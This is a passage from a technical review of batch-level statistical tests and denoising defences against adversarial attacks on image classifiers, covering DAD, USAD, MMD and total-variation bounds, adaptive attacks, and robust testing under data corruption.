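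Accuracy is surprisingly high when few of the images are attacked. With 10% attacked, it is 91.22%. A batch that went through the denoiser would score about 84%, so most of these batches must have gone straight to the classifier. If the classifier then got 94.16% of the clean images right and none of the attacked ones, overall accuracy would be only 84.7%. To bring the total to 91.22%, it must also have got about 65% of the attacked images right, even though an ordinary classifier normally gets almost none right at 8/255.

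These images probably came from an attack on the whole defence. An image that gets past the denoiser and then fools the classifier may not fool the classifier alone. An attacker who expected most queries to be clean would attack the classifier directly. Accuracy could then fall to 84.7% when 10% of queries are adversarial, and to 75.3% at 20% if the batches still passed as clean. The adversarially trained network would do better in both cases, by 7 points at 20%.

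A statistic that is more sensitive to diluted attacks, such as the variance discrepancy of Zhou and colleagues, might help here. However, sending a batch to the denoiser because 10% of it is adversarial also lowers accuracy on the other 90%. DAD makes one decision for all 100 images, so a better detector cannot remove this trade-off.

### Training time and speed

DAD needs much less computation than diffusion purification because its denoiser processes each image once instead of in many small steps. Zhang and colleagues classified the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images in 32 seconds on one A100 graphics card. Two cards took just over three minutes to classify the 50,000 ImageNet validation images, or less than 4 milliseconds per image. This doesn't include the time spent waiting for a batch to fill.

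Training the kernel and the denoiser took 56 minutes on two cards for CIFAR-10 and almost 10 hours on four cards for ImageNet. The ImageNet training used only 100 images per class, or about 8% of the training set. That is little data for such varied photographs, but the classifier that supplies the features and the classification loss had already been trained on labelled ImageNet images.

Both the kernel and the denoiser depend on this classifier, so a developer who replaced it would probably have to retrain them. A diffusion purifier does not depend on any one classifier. DAD's low compute use is therefore most clearly an advantage for a service that keeps the same classifier for a long time and receives many queries.

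### Is the discrepancy the easier target?

On ImageNet, DAD beats both purifiers by at least 7.13 percentage points on clean images and 11.70 on attacked ones. Zhang and colleagues cite this lead as evidence that comparing two distributions is easier than estimating a density, especially on large datasets.

But their own results don't show that the advantage over density models grows with the dataset. The table below gives DAD's lead in accuracy under attack, in percentage points.

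| DAD's lead over | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Lee and Kim's purifier | 11.7 | 11.7 |
| DiffPure | 20.7 | 15.1 |
| Best adversarially trained network | 4.2 | 18.9 |

The lead over Lee and Kim's purifier is the same on both datasets, and the lead over DiffPure is smaller on ImageNet. Only the lead over adversarial training, which does not estimate a density, is larger on ImageNet. The comparison is rough because the datasets differ in budget and classifier as well as size, but it gives little support to the claim about large datasets.

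DAD's lead over purifiers on clean images does grow, from 4.0 points to 7.1. On CIFAR-10, the detector accounts for all of that lead, since the denoiser alone has lower clean accuracy than either purifier. This is evidence that comparing distributions is useful, because a two-sample test can identify batches that a defence should leave unchanged. But a developer could put the same detector in front of DiffPure. The combined defence would still use a density model, and it would probably have much higher clean accuracy than DiffPure alone.

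The cause of DAD's lead on attacked images is harder to identify, because its denoiser learns from adversarial examples, true labels and the gradients of the classifier it protects, all of which the two purifiers lack. Density models can also learn from adversarial examples. *ADBM* trains a diffusion purifier to map noised adversarial images to clean ones, and its accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 was on average 4.4 percentage points higher than DiffPure's. Such a purifier would be a fairer comparison for DAD than one trained without adversarial examples.

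Purifiers can also improve for reasons unrelated to how hard a density is to estimate. *NADD* (Nguyen, Ta and colleagues, 2026) increased the noise throughout the diffusion process and reached 44.23% on ImageNet against AutoAttack at 4/255. This is lower than DAD's 53.85%, although the attacks were different.

DAD also differs from DiffPure in that it compares images mainly by their semantic features, whereas DiffPure models raw pixels. *CLIPure* (2025) shows that a density-based defence can use features too. It models how likely an image is in the feature space of CLIP, a network that matches images with captions, and moves the image's features towards more likely values. One version models likelihood with a diffusion model of the features. The other uses no generative model and measures likelihood by the similarity between the image's features and those of the phrase "a photo of a". Some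 of DAD's advantage over DiffPure may therefore come from using features instead of pixels.

The statistical theory also does not predict that DAD's denoiser should need less data than a density model. The large reductions in sample size apply to yes-or-no tests, whereas training a denoiser requires a direction in which to change every image. MMD supplies this direction through the witness function, which is the average similarity to clean images minus the average similarity to denoised ones. Lowering the MMD moves each denoised image toward higher values of this function. With a Gaussian kernel, each average is a kernel density estimate up to a constant factor, so the denoiser follows the slope of the difference between two smoothed densities, while a diffusion purifier follows the slope of one. Under Sugiyama and colleagues' bound, the error in estimating a density difference shrinks at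 the same kind of rate as the error in estimating a density.

Better support for the claim comes from outside adversarial defence. *Are Images Indistinguishable to Humans Also Indistinguishable to Classifiers?* (2024) found that classifiers can easily tell real photographs from the output of advanced diffusion models. For one such model, this worked with any part of the image and with almost every range of spatial frequencies, apart from very small amounts of low-frequency information. A good generative model can therefore still make errors that a direct comparison reveals. These errors may not be what makes purifiers vulnerable, however, because a purifier only has to remove a perturbation, not produce a convincing photograph from nothing.

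The most informative experiment would be to train DAD's denoiser without the MMD term, keeping the noise, the adversarial examples and the labels. Zhang and colleagues' ablations in the earlier version remove the noise and the detector, but not this term. If the classifier still labelled about 72% of attacked CIFAR-10 images correctly with the denoiser alone, the discrepancy would have contributed almost nothing to the denoiser's robustness. A second control is DUNET's original training method, which brings the features of each denoised image closer to those of its clean original without estimating a discrepancy or a density.

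If removing the MMD term did lower accuracy, researchers could next replace it with a term from a density model of the same features. Both versions would use the same denoiser, labels and adversarial examples, and researchers could train them on 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 images. If the MMD version reached a given accuracy with fewer images, that would be direct evidence that the discrepancy is easier to learn. Researchers would need to measure accuracy against an attack designed for each version, because a denoiser can also score well when the attack is weak.

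## When the attacker knows about the test

Statistical guarantees for two-sample tests, such as power that tends to 100% as the samples grow, assume that both distributions are fixed. An attacker chooses the second distribution, and can do so after learning the defender's statistic, batch size and threshold. The defence then depends on the test's power against the attacker's best choice, which cannot be higher than its power against PGD or any other standard attack and may be much lower.

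### What an attacker might have to give up

Gao and colleagues argue that images altered to fool the test are less able to mislead the classifier. Attacked images must look more like clean ones as a group to pass, which should limit the harm they can do. The error bound in the previous section quantifies this limit: an attack can raise the error rate by no more than the TV distance between clean and attacked images. An attacker who reduced that distance to 0.01 could raise the error rate by at most one percentage point.

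But the attacker only has to keep the test's statistic below its threshold at the batch size in use, and the statistic can be small even when the TV distance is large. In Zhang and colleagues' white-box evaluation of DAD on ImageNet, the attack cut the unprotected classifier's accuracy from 78.61% to 0.46%, so the TV distance must have been at least 0.78. Yet nearly all the attacked batches had an MMD² below 0.03, and DAD's threshold was 0.02, so an attack that lowered MMD² by another third could have passed.

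### How little a detection guarantees

If a test on n queries detects an attack, the clean and attacked distributions must differ by a minimum amount:

n × TV ≥ power − false-alarm rate

The proof has two steps. The first, used in *Certifying total-variation contamination by betting on trimmed kernel witnesses* (Inouzhe, 2026), is that for any function with values between 0 and 1, the averages under two distributions differ by at most their TV distance. A test is such a function of a whole batch, equal to 1 if it rejects the batch and 0 otherwise. Its average is the false-alarm rate for clean batches and the power for attacked ones, so these two rates differ by at most the TV distance between the distributions of clean and attacked batches.

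The second step goes from batches to single images. One can always draw a clean and an attacked image together so that each follows its own distribution and the two differ with probability TV. Among n such pairs, the chance that the images differ in at least one pair is at most n × TV. If they differ in none, the two batches are the same and the test treats them alike.

For a very good test, with 100 queries, a false-alarm rate of 5% and a power of 99%, the inequality guarantees only that TV is at least 0.94/100, or about 0.01. Using the exact chance that some pair differs, 1 − (1 − TV)^100, raises this bound to about 0.03.

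The same reasoning applies to two versions of an attack. To reduce the test's power from 99% to 5%, an attacker has to shift the distribution of attacked images by a TV distance of at least 0.0094. A shift that small would lower the classifier's error rate by less than one percentage point. Evading the test may require a much larger shift in practice, but a high detection rate doesn't guarantee that.

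Suppose one in 20 attacked images had a mark that never occurs in clean photographs. A test that looked for the mark would catch 99.4% of attacked batches of 100 images, with no false alarms. An attacker who removed the mark would pass this test, and the other 95% of attacked images would do as much harm as before.

The inequality also limits the power of every test, whatever statistic it uses. If only one query in 2,000 is adversarial, TV is at most 0.0005, and no test on 100 queries with a 5% false-alarm rate can have power above 10%. At that rate, a service with a million queries a day would still receive 500 adversarial images a day.

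### What a pass guarantees

The defenders' argument works only if a batch that passes the test comes from a distribution close to the clean one. Hore and Barber (2026), in *Distribution-free certificate of similarity between distributions with blurred total variation distance*, prove that samples cannot establish this without further assumptions. For continuous distributions, any method that gives a valid upper limit on TV with 95% confidence must return the useless limit of 1 at least 95% of the time. This holds in one dimension, for samples of any size, and even when the two distributions are identical.

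To see why, imagine that someone splits two billion photographs at random into two halves and draws 100 from each. The halves have no photograph in common, so TV is 1. But two sets of 100 drawn from the same half would also almost never share a photograph, so nobody could tell from the samples whether they came from different halves or the same one. A valid upper limit on TV has to be 1 when the halves are different, so it will usually be 1 when they are the same.

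Inouzhe proves a similar result even for densities on the interval from 0 to 1 that never exceed 2, so ruling out very concentrated distributions does not help. MMD has the same limitation, because fine ripples in a density barely change it. Data can show that TV is large, and Inouzhe's method computes lower bounds on it that are valid at every sample size, but the defenders' argument needs an upper bound.

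Hore and Barber instead add the same kind of random noise to both samples and construct valid upper limits on the TV distance between the noisy versions. Such a limit would cap the harm to a classifier that receives the noisy images, as long as the noise doesn't hide the true labels. For small batches of photographs, it would probably be uninformative. Two CIFAR-10 images are typically about 20 apart, so noise with a standard deviation of 0.25 per value, the amount DAD adds, leaves them about 80 standard deviations apart. The noisy versions of two samples would then hardly overlap, and the limit would stay close to 1.

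### Results against adaptive attacks

Theory therefore doesn't settle how much an attacker has to give up, and we need experiments to find out. The MMD test on raw pixels failed in 2017 even against an attacker who didn't know about it, so the relevant evidence comes from tests on semantic features.

Gao and colleagues compared three sets of images. Ordinary adversarial examples, optimised only against the classifier, fooled it 100% of the time. Images optimised only against the test fooled the classifier 89% of the time, and images optimised against both fooled it 61% of the time. The test still detected all three sets.

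The fall from 100% to 61% fits the argument that attackers must give up some effectiveness to pass the test. But oddly, images optimised against both targets fooled the classifier less often than images optimised against the test alone, so the joint attack was probably far from the best possible. The test also detected these images, so the experiment doesn't measure how harmful an attack can be when it passes.

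Gao and colleagues also attacked only a version of the test with a fixed kernel. They argue that an attacker can do no more, because the full test tunes its kernel on part of the suspicious data after the attack. Tuning the kernel this late makes the attacker's task harder, but it adjusts only three numbers, and an attacker who knows the procedure could try to predict their values.

In 2026, Zhou and colleagues tested USAD and its two components against attacks designed to fool the classifier while keeping the statistic low. Each row of the table shows a test's power against an attack aimed at that test, on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 4/255 and only adversarial images in the batch.

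| Test | 10 queries | 20 queries | 30 queries | 50 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VD alone | 18.6% | 32.6% | 41.6% | 61.4% |
| PCD alone | 38.8% | 71.4% | 76.8% | 91.4% |
| USAD | 81.8% | 99.8% | 100% | 100% |

VD lost the most power, although it had detected every batch when the attacker ignored it. Zhou and colleagues suggest that an attacker can adjust the spread of the features fairly easily, but has more difficulty making the features stable under noise while still fooling the classifier. USAD kept more of its power than either component, perhaps because the attacker had to suppress two signals at once.

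They also point out that larger batches restore the test's power when an adaptive attack has reduced it. But the theory behind this assumes a fixed attack, and an attacker who learns that the batches have grown can aim for a smaller discrepancy.

In both cases the people who designed the test also designed the attack on it. The same was true of the thirteen defences that Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues circumvented in 2020. In 2022 Kaya and colleagues, whom Zhou and colleagues cite, found that attackers can evade statistical detectors.

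### Detecting and classifying single inputs

In *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, Tramèr (2021) proved that detecting attacks on single inputs is almost as hard as robust classification. This holds even though a detector only has to flag an attack, while a robust classifier has to recover the right answer.

Tramèr's detector takes one image and returns either a label or a rejection. It is robust for a clean image x at distance ε if it labels x correctly and if, for every image within ε of x, it returns either the correct label or a rejection. Such a detector can be turned into a classifier that works as follows:

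1. Run the detector on the input. If it returns a label, use that label.
2. If it rejects the input, search all images within ε/2 for one that the detector accepts, and use the label of that image.

Suppose an attacker has moved x by at most ε/2. The search will find an image that the detector accepts, because x itself is accepted and is within ε/2 of the input. Any image it finds is within ε/2 of the input and therefore within ε of x, where the detector never returns a wrong label. So the classifier is correct for every perturbation up to ε/2.

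Error-correcting codes follow the same rule. If a sender transmits every bit three times, the receiver can detect up to two flipped bits in a group of three but can correct only one.

The search is far too slow for real images, but it needs no extra training data. Tramèr also proved the converse, that a classifier robust at ε/2 can be turned into a slow detector robust at ε. Robust detection at 8/255 therefore needs about as much data as robust classification at 4/255.

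Tramèr used this to check the claims made for 14 published detectors, and found that the results for 12 of them implied classifiers far more robust than any that existed. One detector's results on CIFAR-10 implied a classifier with 75% accuracy against perturbations with a Euclidean length of 1.45, when the best existing classifier reached 30%. Most of the evaluations had used attacks that were not designed to evade the detector, which is the most likely explanation for these results.

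Defences with mathematically proven robustness match the reduction much better. On CIFAR-10, the best proven accuracy was 37% for a detector at 8/255 and 39% for a classifier at 4/255.

The 12 detectors could still be as good as they seemed if slow classifiers can be much more robust than fast ones. Tramèr knew of no technique that uses extra computing time to achieve this, and cited evidence that a shortage of data limits robustness more than a shortage of computing does.

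### Applying the reduction to batches

The proof doesn't directly cover two-sample tests, because it applies to detectors that classify each image separately. Power is also a weaker guarantee, because it is an average over random batches from one attack, whereas Tramèr's definition covers every permitted change to an image. Zhou and colleagues cite Tramèr's result when explaining why they test batches, which lets them control the false-alarm rate but not classify single images.

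However, the proof carries over to any batch test that is robust in Tramèr's sense. The defender treats 50 images as one long input and fixes the test's random shuffles in advance. Suppose the test accepts a clean batch but rejects every version of it, with changes of up to 8/255, on which the classifier gets fewer than 45 images right. If an attacker changes the clean batch by up to 4/255, the defender can search for an accepted batch within 4/255 of the altered one. The clean batch is within reach, and any batch the search finds is within 8/255 of the clean one, so the classifier gets at least 45 of its 50 labels right.

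The defender would then have 90% accuracy at 4/255, whereas the best CIFAR-10 classifier in Tramèr's comparison, trained without extra data, got 79%. So a batch test that withstood every attack at 8/255 would also be a major advance in robust classification. USAD's 100% power at that budget doesn't imply such an advance, because it applies to only five attacks. Testing batches makes those five much easier to detect, but defending against all attacks is still difficult.

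### Tests on corrupted data

An attacker can also interfere with the test itself, for instance by slipping images into the reference set or sending queries meant to cause false alarms. *The Full Landscape of Robust Mean Testing* (Canonne, Hopkins and colleagues, 2023) studies such interference for tests of whether a Gaussian mean is zero.

A single corrupted observation can fool the simplest test, which checks whether the data's average vector is unusually long. With 100 observations in 10,000 dimensions, each observation has a length of about 100, and the sum of 99 of them has a length of about 995. An ordinary new observation is almost perpendicular to that sum. But an attacker who can see the other data can choose an observation of the same length that points in the direction of the sum, which raises the squared length of the total by about 14 times its usual chance fluctuation.

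Better tests exist, but they need more data. Suppose an attacker sees all the observations and then replaces a share η of them. In d dimensions, detecting a mean of length ε takes the larger of √d/ε² and dη²/ε⁴ observations, ignoring constants and logarithms. With a million dimensions and ε = 0.5, that is 4,000 observations if 1% are corrupted and 40,000 if 5% are, compared with 4 million for estimating the mean. The advantage over estimation disappears as η approaches ε.

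If the attacker has to choose the corrupted observations without seeing the others, about 9,000 observations are in principle enough in the 5% case. But the only known test that works with so few is too slow to use, and Canonne and colleagues give evidence that every fast test needs the full 40,000.

For MMD, Schrab and Kim (2024), in *Robust Kernel Hypothesis Testing under Data Corruption*, keep the permutation test and raise its threshold. The user specifies the largest number r of points that an attacker might have replaced. If replacing one point can change the statistic by at most Δ, the new test rejects when

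statistic > permutation threshold + 2rΔ

The factor of 2 is there because corrupted points can raise the statistic by rΔ and also lower the permutation threshold by rΔ. With a Gaussian kernel and 100 points in each sample, Δ is about 0.014. Allowing for five corrupted points therefore adds 0.14 to the MMD threshold, which is at least as much as chance alone contributes to the statistic on average.

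Schrab and Kim prove that the false-alarm rate stays at its nominal level whatever the attacker does with the r points. The test still reliably detects any MMD above a constant multiple of 1/√n or r/n, whichever is larger, and no test can improve on this by more than a constant factor. Corrupting up to about √n points therefore weakens the test only slightly.

This protects a defender against forced false alarms and against tampering that hides a large difference. It does not help find a few adversarial images among many clean ones, because a test with r = 5 is built to tolerate five arbitrary images and therefore to pass a batch in which five queries are adversarial.

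Another option is to check some of the data by hand. *Distribution Testing in the Presence of Arbitrarily Dominant Noise with Verification Queries* (2025) studies a tester who can verify individual observations when an attacker chooses the distribution of the contamination, which may make up most of the sample. If a fraction λ of the data is genuine, comparing two distributions over k outcomes takes about k/(ε²λ) observations and 1/(ε²λ) verifications, ignoring constants and logarithms. With a million outcomes, ε = 0.1 and half the data genuine, the test needs about 200 million observations, so testing no longer takes fewer samples than learning. But it needs only about 200 verifications, and this number does not grow with the number of outcomes.

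A person looking at an adversarial image would not notice the perturbation, but could check whether the classifier's label is right. Such checks measure the harm directly, and they can put a useful upper limit on the error rate, unlike on the TV distance. If the classifier is right on all 59 queries picked at random from the stream, its error rate is below 5% with 95% confidence, whatever distribution the attacker has chosen.
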